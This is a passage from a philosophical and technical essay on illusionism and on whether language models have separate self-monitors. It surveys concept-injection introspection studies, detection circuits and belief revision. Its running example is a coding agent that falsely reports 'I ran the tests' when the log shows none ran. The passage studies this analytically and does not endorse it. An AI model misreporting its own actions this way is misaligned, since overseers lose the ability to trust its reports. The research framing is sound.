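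Only part of this applies to the coding agent. Premises 2 to 5 would not make "I ran the tests" seem infallible, because a test run is not an inner state that appears by resembling itself. An agent could easily represent the possibility that it only seems to have run the tests. But if its monitor were encapsulated, the report would persist even after the agent accepted the log.

Kammerer offers no direct evidence that people have a module with these principles. He calls his theory a "how possibly" explanation, meaning that if the mind works this way, illusionism would seem absurd even if it were true. In its favour, many psychologists and philosophers already hold that self-knowledge depends on a theory of mind, and the idea that experiences resemble their objects recurs throughout the history of philosophy. But neither point shows that the theory of mind is innate or encapsulated, and the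 limit on correction depends on that.

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues for a similar limit on different grounds. He suggests that judgements seem fallible when people have a way to check them and are disposed to use it. A person can check a tomato's colour by looking again, but has no such way to check how the tomato seems. On his account, an encapsulated module therefore produces the intuition that judgements about how things seem are infallible. A brain scan that revealed a mistake might weaken a person's belief that these judgements are infallible, but the intuition would remain. Shabasson calls this hypothesis speculative. If it is right, an agent that had a similar module and habitually checked its log would regard its reports about commands as fallible, but its reports about its own confidence, which no log records, might seem infallible to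 it.

### Rich and sparse illusions

A false report can be stubborn even if the monitor behind it misrepresents nothing. In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, Kammerer calls an illusion *rich* if a process that beliefs cannot affect produces an incorrect representation. In a *sparse* illusion, that process produces an incomplete but not incorrect representation, and the person then draws a false conclusion from it, which beliefs can correct.

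Armstrong's example of a sparse illusion is a stage trick in which a black cloth covers a woman's head against a dark background. Spectators do not see a head, and some conclude that she has none. Someone who knows the trick gets the same visual information but doesn't draw that conclusion.

The coding agent could make either kind of mistake. Suppose that its monitor reports only "no test failure recorded", and the agent infers that the tests ran and passed. A log showing that no tests ran can fully correct this mistake, because the monitor's report is still true. But if the monitor itself reports "I ran the tests", its report contradicts the log, and the agent has to discount one of them.

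Illusionists disagree about which kind of illusion consciousness is. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention. He compares this to vision, which presents white light without showing that it is a mixture of colours. Kammerer classes this as a sparse-illusion theory, along with Dennett's comparison of consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano prefers the word "caricature", because there is a real process behind the distorted picture. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has explored the possibility that introspection represents sensations as having a qualitative nature that they lack, which would be a rich illusion. Kammerer notes in *Can you believe it?* that sensations would still seem to have that nature to someone who accepted this hypothesis.

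Kammerer argues that the illusion of consciousness is rich, on the grounds that people accept other corrections of incomplete pictures without much trouble. Hardly any educated adult insists that white light is pure or that a computer contains little folders. If the illusion were sparse, people should accept just as easily that experiences are physical. He argues that they plainly find this harder, so the illusion is not sparse. He cites a survey of 3,226 respondents, mostly professional philosophers and graduate students, in which 27.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Only 16% found it inconceivable that a being could be physically identical to a human and lack consciousness.

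The survey is weak evidence of encapsulation. It records considered opinions, and 56% of respondents endorsed physicalism. Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, notes that there has been little research on how widely people outside philosophy share these intuitions. A defender of sparse illusions could also attribute the resistance to strongly held religious or philosophical beliefs. Kammerer replies that if argument can change those beliefs, they do not explain why the resistance persists, and if it cannot, the theory has brought back a rich illusion. But a belief can last a lifetime even if evidence could in principle change it.

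Sparse theories face Chalmers's objection that an incomplete picture does not by itself explain why something seems to be missing. For example, a person whose head is hidden behind someone else's does not usually look headless. Rich theories have to explain why evolution would produce a mechanism that represents properties nothing has ever had. Kammerer accepts that this is a problem, and his comparison with white light and folders does not solve it.

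### A realist reply

Realists about consciousness think that introspective judgments persist even in people who disbelieve them because the judgments are true. Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would if illusionism of Kammerer's kind were true, and that this kind of illusionism is therefore false. An illusionist will answer that the theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but his evidence is that people feel pain, and predicting their conviction that they do does not account for the pain itself. He admits that the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting, but thinks the realist is right.

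Illusionists can press the point by asking what causes the conviction. If a complete explanation of why people judge that they are conscious had no role for consciousness, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the judgement to be true. Chalmers's preferred response is that consciousness may itself carry out the processes that produce the judgement, much as neurons carry out a computation that a scientist can describe without mentioning neurons. He concedes that nobody has yet worked this out satisfactorily. (He also objects to a 2016 version of Kammerer's theory that it explains resistance to calling consciousness an illusion, but not the equal resistance to saying simply that there are no experiences. The 2019 version may face a similar problem, because its contradiction arises only when someone says that an experience appears without existing.)

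Both sides can accept that no argument will remove the impression of being conscious, so its persistence does not settle whether it is true. Similarly, a monitor that the agent's log cannot correct may or may not be reliable. It might report a test run only when one has taken place, or it might report one after every repair, even if no tests ran. Its report is good evidence that the tests ran only in the first case.

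### A toy machine with an incomplete self-model

With a small program, we can work out the effect of a correction exactly. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes an agent that Buck Shlegeris wrote in Python. The agent's "experiences" are colours, which the program stores in memory as numbers from 0 to 255. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 and 0 are one step apart. To answer a question, the program sends everything the agent "knows" to Z3, a program that proves statements from a list of assumptions, or *axioms*.

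Z3 receives only the sizes of the differences between the stored numbers. The agent can therefore tell whether two colours are the same, and whether one colour is closer to a second or a third, but when someone asks whether the fourth colour was 20, it answers "I don't know". Muehlhauser compares this with the difficulty people have in describing what red looks like without comparing it with other colours. The agent also concludes that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences, because Shlegeris gave it axioms based on the 2016 version of Kammerer's theory.

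Suppose the agent has seen four colours, with stored values of 20, 30, 20 and 25. If Z3 treats the values as unknown numbers on the wheel, 512 sets of values fit the differences, because the first colour could be any of 256 numbers and the differences could run in either direction round the wheel from it. Muehlhauser does not describe telling the agent a value, and the agent's two kinds of command provide no way to do so, but a programmer could add "the first colour was 20" as an axiom. The agent would then answer "yes" when asked whether the first or third colour was 20. It would still answer "I don't know" when asked whether the second was 30, because 10 is also ten steps from 20. Adding an axiom that the second was 30 would fix the fourth at 25.

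The agent's ignorance is therefore correctable, because it comes from missing input and not from resistance to new beliefs. For the same reason, the agent is easy to mislead. If the programmer says instead that the first colour was 200, all the differences still fit, so the agent accepts the false value and reports that the third colour was 200 as well. The correct number is in memory, but the prover has no access to it. If the programmer then truthfully adds that the second colour was 30, the two values are 86 steps apart on the wheel instead of ten. The axioms now contradict each other, and nothing in them indicates which value is wrong.

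A direct challenge to the self-model has the same effect. If a programmer adds the axiom "you were mistaken about your first experience", it contradicts the axioms from which the agent concludes that such mistakes are impossible. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a prover that ignored this could prove both "yes" and "no" to any question. Z3 can instead report that its axioms contain a contradiction. Because the program sends Z3 all the axioms with every question, a contradiction about one experience would prevent the agent from answering even simple questions about the other colours until someone removed an axiom.

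Kammerer describes something different in people. A convinced illusionist still has the impression of being conscious and can still answer questions about other things. The toy agent keeps its self-model and its other beliefs in a single list, so it cannot hold a belief while a separate module keeps producing the opposite verdict. Modelling that would require two sets of axioms and a limit on what could pass between them. The program illustrates how an incomplete self-model can lead to odd conclusions about experience, but not how a self-model could be encapsulated from contrary beliefs.

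### What a logic of belief revision adds

In an appendix, Shlegeris notes that *first-order logic*, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" in which he wrote the axioms, cannot express the idea "that you believe one thing by default, but could be convinced" otherwise. This is because adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. If "the monitor reports a test run" and "whatever the monitor reports is true" imply that a test ran, they still imply it after the agent adds "no test ran", so the agent's beliefs now contradict each other.

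Shlegeris mentions *default logic* as a possible remedy. Its rules have built-in exceptions, such as "accept the monitor's report unless something the agent knows contradicts it." An agent with this rule would believe "I ran the tests" until it learned otherwise, and would then drop the belief without contradiction. If it also trusted the log only by default, the log and the monitor's report could each block the other, and the agent would need another rule to choose between them. Shlegeris doubts that such logics closely resemble human reasoning, which he thinks is more like a set of flawed shortcuts on top of something like probability. But he thinks they might be useful for simple models like this one.

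A theory of *belief revision* describes how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. The standard version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, has three operations. *Expansion* adds a belief and its consequences. *Contraction* removes a belief, along with enough others that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a belief while keeping the set consistent, provided the new belief is not itself contradictory. For example, to revise its beliefs to include "no test ran", an agent first removes "the tests ran" by contraction and then adds "no test ran" by expansion.

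In the contraction, the agent has to give up at least one of two beliefs, that its monitor reported a test run or that whatever the monitor reports is true. The theory determines which by ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If the agent is surer of what the monitor reported than of the monitor's reliability, it keeps the first belief and drops the second. It can then believe, without contradiction, that the monitor reported a test run and that none took place. If the ranking were reversed, the agent would deny that the monitor had reported a test run.

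Standard belief revision always accepts new information, so an agent that takes in "no test ran" has already decided to trust the log. To leave that open, the agent can instead take in "the log shows no test run" and hold the log's reliability as a separate belief. It then gives up its trust in either the log or the monitor, whichever is less entrenched. The logic makes this choice explicit, but the entrenchment ordering has to come from evidence about how often each source is wrong.

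Revision also changes only what the agent believes, so an encapsulated monitor would still report "I ran the tests" at the next query.

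## Whether language models contain a separate self-monitor

Developers do not build a self-monitor into a language model. Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers with the same basic design, and no layer is designed to report on the others. If training has produced a self-monitor anyway, researchers can find it only by experiment. The architecture would limit which of the model's conclusions the self-monitor could use, wherever it was.

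### What the one-way flow of information allows

Information in a transformer never passes from higher layers back to lower ones, so what a monitor can use depends on which layers it occupies. Suppose, for illustration, that the coding agent runs on a model with 60 layers and that training has produced a monitor in layers 20 to 30. The log is in the context, but the model has to take account of every command in it to conclude that no test ran. If this conclusion first forms in layer 40, the monitor cannot use it.

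If the agent answers without first writing out its reasoning, the monitor cannot use that conclusion, because layers 20 to 30 have finished processing the current token by the time the conclusion forms. These layers run again on the next token and can draw on earlier tokens, but only on what the layers below them computed there, so they cannot use the conclusion for the rest of the message. Layers 41 to 60 can use it, and may produce the sentence "I did not run the tests". This corrects the agent's statement, but the monitor's own output is still "I ran the tests".

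If the agent reasons in writing, it might first write "The log contains no test command". Layers 20 to 30 can then use those words when the agent writes its final message. The harness could have the same effect by adding "No test command has run in this session" to the prompt. The log is also in the prompt, but it only lists commands, so the monitor would have to infer that no test had run.

Even when a path to the monitor is open, training determines whether the monitor uses the information it can reach. The limit also depends on which layers the conclusion and the monitor are in. If the model computed the conclusion in layer 15, the monitor could use it without the model writing it out first, and a monitor in one of the last layers could use almost everything the model computes.

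Every other process in the model has the same limit. A process that handles grammar in layer 20, for example, also cannot use what layer 40 computes. Because information flows one way, a monitor could not use some of the model's beliefs, which is the weaker of the two kinds of encapsulation that Carruthers distinguishes. One-way flow does not show that a monitor exists, or that it would ignore the beliefs it could use.

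### Concept injection

The best-known search for self-monitoring in language models is Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey put a known state into a model and checked whether the model reported it. Simply asking a model about its inner states proves little, because it could be imitating the many descriptions of inner states in its training data.

Lindsey obtained a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The prompt was the same on every trial, but on some trials Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations in one layer while the model read the question and answered it.

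A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept before otherwise using the word, and stayed coherent. With the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of Anthropic's public models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the response denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the text incoherent.

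Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness, and the design addresses each of them:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be correct, so the model has to name the right concept.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend on the state and change if the state changes. Adding the vector tests this directly.
- **Internality.** The state must not reach the description through text the model has already written, so the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept.
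- **Metacognitive representation.** A model with "bread" injected might say "bread" on impulse, but to answer "yes, I detect something" it has to register that its state is unusual.

Lindsey concedes that the evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect.

The model reported some late-layer injections only after it had written the injected word. After one injection of "amphitheaters", it first wrote that it detected nothing, then used the word mid-sentence where it made no sense, called this odd, and reported the injection. One-way flow predicts this pattern because a late injection leaves few layers that can detect it, but once the model has written the word, every layer can process it.

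Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles the coding agent's report about its own past. Lindsey forced a model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of what it had been about to write.

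With a similar check, the agent might detect that it never prepared to run the tests, even without the log. But the check depends on an accurate trace, and a false trace misled the model much as a doctored log would. The check was most sensitive in a different layer, slightly over halfway through the model. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for such tasks rather than one general one.

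### What the models detect

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes", whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection in the lowest layer, the model seemed to detect injections with 97% accuracy. But the injection raised its score for "yes" relative to "no" about as much on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22), as on the question about injections (3.19). *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in the same model, but says larger models may not have it. Injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to Lindsey's control questions.

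The small model could still locate an injected concept, which a bias towards "yes" cannot explain. Hahami and colleagues gave it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. At best it chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. It succeeded only when the concept was injected in the lowest layers, and accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough later layers to process the injected concept before its own computation dampens it.

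*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and added more unusual control questions. At many layers, injections led the models to report an injection in *another* model about as often as in themselves. Even at one of the better layers for Qwen3-235B, strong injections led the model to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, the models reported their own injections more often than they affirmed any of the control claims, so some of the effect remains, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

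The surviving ability is mostly noticing that something is odd. Detection reached 54% in Qwen and 32% in Llama 3.1 405B at the best layers, while correct identification never exceeded 14% in either model. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words with no evident relation to the injected concept, as one would expect if the model detected a change but had to guess what it was.

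Three further results separate detection from identification:

- **Timing.** The answer to whether there was an injection was often clear from the first word. Wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words in, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.
- **Stopping the injection early.** When Lederman and Mahowald injected the concept only while Qwen read the prompt, detection barely changed, but for injections in middle and late layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Many correct answers therefore seem to come from the injection pushing the model towards the word as it writes.
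- **A hint in the text.** When the conversation already contained the injected word as an odd remark by the model, identification in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the odd remark never produced a false report.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, in which a real signal that something has happened comes with a made-up account of what it was. The guess about what happened draws heavily on whatever other information is available, including the text. The hint also affected detection, but less. An agent with a monitor like this might notice that something about its session was unusual, then fill in the details from habit ("I ran the tests") or from the log. Those details would be easy to correct.

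### The circuits behind the reports

Two studies looked inside models for the parts that produce these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, with injections in layer 37. It breaks the model's computation into *features*, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content, and finds two groups of features that matter for detection.

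Features of the first group, the *gates*, make the model more likely to answer "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything, so "no" is the default. Features of the second group, the *evidence carriers*, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates. When enough carriers are active, the gates turn off and the model can answer "yes". The carriers are most concentrated in layer 38, just after the injection, and the gates in layers 45 to 61.

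Macar and colleagues tested this by intervening on the gates and evidence carriers. When they reset the most important gates to their level without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from an injected run into an untouched one produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials. Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Identification depended much less on the gates. In trials that forced the model to name a concept, the same reset reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

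The circuit seems to develop during later training. The untuned version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and its main gate responded much more weakly. In OLMo, another open model, the ability to detect injections appeared during the training stage that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one.

Some of what the circuit detects is missing from the model's answer. Fine-tuning teaches many models to deny having thoughts, and removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false reports also rose from 0% to 7.3%. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered "no" after an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without one, and the late layers reversed this. A late process can therefore change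 a model's statement without changing the earlier signal. In the same way, the agent's late layers could produce "I did not run the tests" while its monitor stayed unchanged.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a stricter task. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Only its first output token counted, so it could not use its own answer as a clue. Three models from different families gave the right label in 44 to 66% of trials with an injection, but these figures cover only concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The models also reported injections that had not happened. Llama 3.1 8B did this in about 37% of trials without an injection.

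This study traced the answers to *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models reported the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3 to 5%. When the researchers set the gate heads to their uninjected state, the models tended to answer "none" even if the router heads carried the location. The two roles overlap somewhat, since both groups affect how often the model reports a position.

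Both studies use the word "gate", but they describe different parts. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. The difference may come from the tasks, because naming a position requires the model to carry information from one token to another. Either way, researchers found different machinery when they used different tasks to study the same kind of disturbance, which supports Lindsey's suggestion that there are several narrow mechanisms.

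### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) present the most serious challenge to this work. They accept that the models detect something but dispute that this is introspection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and what they call second-order computation.

A self-report shows privileged access only if it depends on internal states in a way that no one could infer from the input alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* sets a stricter test, which Lindsey endorses. The process that produces the self-report must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with no more computation.

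Some apparent successes do not show that a model has privileged access to its own activations. In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model examples of the sorting, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched the model's accuracy with a simple classifier trained on the sentences' word representations from before the model processed them. When they made the sorting arbitrary, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group.

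Another experiment tested whether a model could report the strength of its conflicting beliefs. The model had stored one fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and was given text that supported another city, such as Rome. It then had to predict how strongly its own layers represented one of the two beliefs, choosing from three levels. For the stored belief, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The model's success therefore does not show that it used information about its internal conflict.

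Other results do suggest that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but not that they have a separate monitor. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of their answer, without writing out any reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But a model can do this by starting the computation that would produce the answer and reporting the result, as Singh and colleagues point out about similar work. If the coding agent answered a question about the tests this way, it would report what it would normally do after a repair. An agent that usually runs the tests would then say "I ran the tests" even in a session where it had not.

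Concept injection meets the condition by design, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. However, an injected concept can leak into the answer and give an observer a clue. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that earlier injection studies did not compare the model with an independent observer of its visible output. Scoring only the first token avoids most of the leakage.

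A report comes from second-order computation if the model produces it from a representation *about* another of its representations. The content of that higher-order representation might be "my normal processing has changed". Every computation in a language model uses its internal states, so using them does not make a computation second-order. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its representation of the review's tone, but this does not amount to introspecting on that representation.

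Singh and colleagues give an example of how a report can easily mislead. Suppose an injection makes the activations unusually large, and a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed a certain size. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state without going through the text, so it would meet the condition of privileged access. But the rule works like a metal strip that bends in the heat, and calling it a representation of the model's own processing would add nothing to the explanation.

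### When the prompt causes the anomaly

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is unusual" were true on the same trials, so a model that detected only the second would get the same score as one that detected the first. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing in these trials, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

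They first gave models the same two options Lindsey had used, injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B repeated the original pattern, rarely reporting an injection on ordinary trials and correctly reporting one on a fair number of injected trials. Both also often reported an injection on the gaslight trials.

The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injection". Qwen3 32B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, and tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but not with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind.

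These results undercut the claim that the tested models recognise interventions on their activations as such, but they don't show that the models lack all self-monitoring. The gaslight prompt works by changing the model's activations, so the concept probably is unusually prominent in the model. Its report of an injected thought would then be right about the state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could detect the content of a state without detecting its origin. They also say that passing their test would not prove second-order computation, since a simple detector could learn to tell the two sources apart.

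The test covered only open models, because researchers outside Anthropic could not inject concepts into the Claude models that Lindsey used. The Claude models might do better. However, Singh and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B outscored Claude on the original test and still failed the extended one, so a high score with two options does not guarantee success on the extended test.

### What the circuit evidence can answer

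Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a separate second-order process inside the model. A defender of introspection can cite the circuits studied by Macar and colleagues, who could largely switch off detection while leaving much of identification in place, so the model's report does not come straight from the injected concept. In 23.3% of the pairs they tested among well-detected concepts, the difference between the two concepts triggered detection in both directions. A single direction that pushed the model towards "yes" could not explain this result, because reversing it would push the model towards "no".

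The position-naming task also counts against the simplest kind of anomaly detector. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models located them less often than chance, so size alone was not the cue. The models also did not name the positions of the concept words when those words were put into the prompt without an injection. This shows that an out-of-place word is not automatically mistaken for an injection, though adding a word is a much weaker manipulation than telling a model that it is obsessed.

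*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also denies that a process must be either introspection or anomaly detection. Detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspective access under Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the state through an internal process and involves more than putting the state into words. This part of the disagreement is about which definition to use. A detector of unusual internal states would probably qualify under Kammerer and Frankish's loose definition if the rest of the system could use its output.

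None of this establishes the stronger kind of introspection. Singh and colleagues suggest three signs of it:

- **Generality.** A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The evidence carriers cover a great variety of concepts, but all of the disturbances were injected vectors.
- **Use.** The rest of the model should use the information, for example to become more cautious. The circuit studies traced its effect on answers to questions about injections, and whether it affects anything else is still open.
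- **Independence from the cue.** The signal should follow the thing it supposedly represents when the usual cue is absent. The random vectors separate an injection from the mere size of a disturbance, but the gaslight trials suggest that the reports do not separate an injection from other causes of the same state.

A chain from evidence carriers to gates to a "yes" answer could still be an elaborate version of the metal strip. Recording the gates during gaslight trials would help show whether it is. If the gates turned off for an injection but stayed active for the prompt, the circuit would carry information that the models' answers do not use. If they turned off for both, the circuit would detect odd states whatever their origin.

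### Whether these circuits form an encapsulated module

The circuits researchers have found look more like a specialised use of shared parts than a separate module. Many of the gates in Gemma respond to text in or just before negative answers of any kind, so they look like general machinery for producing negative answers. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and some also have ordinary functions. For instance, one that helps to detect an injection of "granite" responds to geological terms. Removing the leading carriers has little effect on detection because the signal is spread across so many of them.

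The gate and router heads are a better candidate for a separate self-monitor because they are few and have fairly distinct roles. But the researchers found them by searching for heads that affected the answers to one task, and do not know whether the same heads respond to other kinds of disturbance. Noticing a forced answer seems to depend on another part of the model. None of these mechanisms is known to be connected to reports about past actions, such as "I ran the tests".

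Other work suggests a shared store rather than separate modules. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the contents a model can put into words to a *global workspace*, a store that many processes in a mind can use at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the reported workspace in a band of intermediate layers. If self-reports draw on such a store, what the agent learned from the log could be available there alongside the material for the report, provided it reached the store early enough.

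These experiments do not settle whether the gates are encapsulated, meaning that the model's other beliefs cannot affect them. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so a gate in layer 45 cannot use a conclusion that first forms in layer 50, but it could use the prompt and anything the lower layers computed from it. The wording of the prompt changes how often models report an injection, which shows that the text influences the reports as a whole. It does not show that beliefs influence the gates, because the wording might affect only the later decision about what to say.

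An experimenter could test whether a belief affects the monitor or only the model's statement by injecting the same vector into two copies of a model and telling one of them, through a source it trusts, that this trial contains no injection. The experimenter would need to compare the copies' gates as well as their answers. If the informed copy answered "no" while its gates were as quiet as the other copy's, its belief would have changed the statement without affecting the monitor. If its gates became active again, the belief would have affected the process that produces the report.

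## Whether information given to a model changes its self-reports

Several experiments come close to this test by injecting the same vector each time and varying the information in the prompt about injections or about the model's own abilities. The results are harder to interpret because every word of the prompt also changes the activations, so the model's internal state differs between prompts even with the same vector. The model may also not believe the information it is given, which further complicates the results.

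### Changing the wording of the question

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* asked Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3-235B about injections in seven ways:

| Framing | What the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The injection rate (50%) and the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" | Moderate detection, no false reports |
| Alternative | An invitation to discuss any concept if the model detected nothing | Moderate detection, no false reports |
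| Sceptical | A false injection rate of 20% and advice to be conservative | Moderate detection, no false reports |
| Anti-reward | A reward for detection but a penalty for naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false reports |
| Structured | A fixed format for the answer ("Detection: Yes/No") | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | A description of injections as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection and more false reports in both models |
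| Unprompted | No mention of injections, only a question about anything unusual | Less detection and more false reports in both models |

With the original wording, Gemma detected an average of 38.2% of injections across 500 concepts. Qwen detected more.

The sceptical framing comes closest to giving the model a false belief about itself. If injections are rarer, the model should require stronger evidence before reporting one, yet both models still detected them at moderate rates. Either they did not believe the 20% figure or it had little influence on their reports. The structured framing probably changed only Gemma's statement, since a required format contains no information about whether an injection occurred.

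Some effects of wording have nothing to do with belief. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10 because certain higher numbers produced false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report an injected thought about apples. A trial number has no intelligible connection with apples, so this effect would not count as penetration by belief.

### Telling a model that it can introspect

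Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which at first seemed unable to detect injections. Vogel injected a "cat" vector while the model processed an opening message and a preset reply, then removed the vector and asked about injected thoughts. The model answered "no", but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" as the next word from 0.15% to 0.52%.

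Vogel then added a document to the opening message. The document stated that the model could introspect, explained how later computation can draw on activations from earlier tokens, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 53% after an injection of "cat" and 20% after one of "bread", but only 0.76% without an injection. When filler text of the same length replaced the document, the probability for "cat" was 4%. When the prompt kept the document but misstated where the injection was, the probability was 22%. The injections did not make the model noticeably more likely to say "yes" to unrelated factual questions.

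*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same model, suggests that the truth of the information mattered less. It used nine concepts and combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of accompanying text. With an accurate description, the document raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, and only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one. But the model did at least as well when the prompt falsely said that researchers had fine-tuned its weights. With the document, its accuracy was 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one, where 50% is chance. When the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and highest, at 84%, when the accompanying text was meaningless filler.

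In Llama 3.3 70B, the document had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than chance. This is hard to explain if the document worked by giving models a true belief about their abilities.

The document made Qwen's answer depend much more on the injection. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. A lower threshold for saying "yes" cannot explain this, because in the simple signal detection model, with equal spread in both conditions, a threshold low enough to produce that rise in detection would also have raised false reports to about a third.

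This could have happened in the monitor or in a later process that normally blocks its signal. Both studies looked for the signal with the *logit lens*, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and shows which words they would make likely. With or without the document, "Yes" gained probability in the upper layers and then lost much of it in the last two or three. Vogel also saw an earlier rise, in layers 46 to 52, but only with the long prompt and a strong injection. The document may therefore have affected something before the final statement.

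However, Vogel injected the vector into the message containing the document, so adding the document also gave the vector more tokens to act on. The filler-text condition controls for this in the final answers, but Vogel did not apply the logit lens to it. The early rise could therefore come from a larger injection rather than from the document's content. The two studies show that text can change the statement a great deal, but not whether it changed the monitor. Neither measured whether the model believed the document.

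### Trained denial

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that asking a model about "injected thoughts" may trigger a denial it learned in training, while a vaguer question avoids this. Such a denial could change what a model says about itself without changing what it detects.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where denials of consciousness come from in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard wording was almost absent from the vast pre-training text but common in the small sets of example dialogues that developers use afterwards. The first stage of this later training made the models speak as an AI by default, and the next stage, which rewards preferred answers, suppressed the remaining claims to have a mind.

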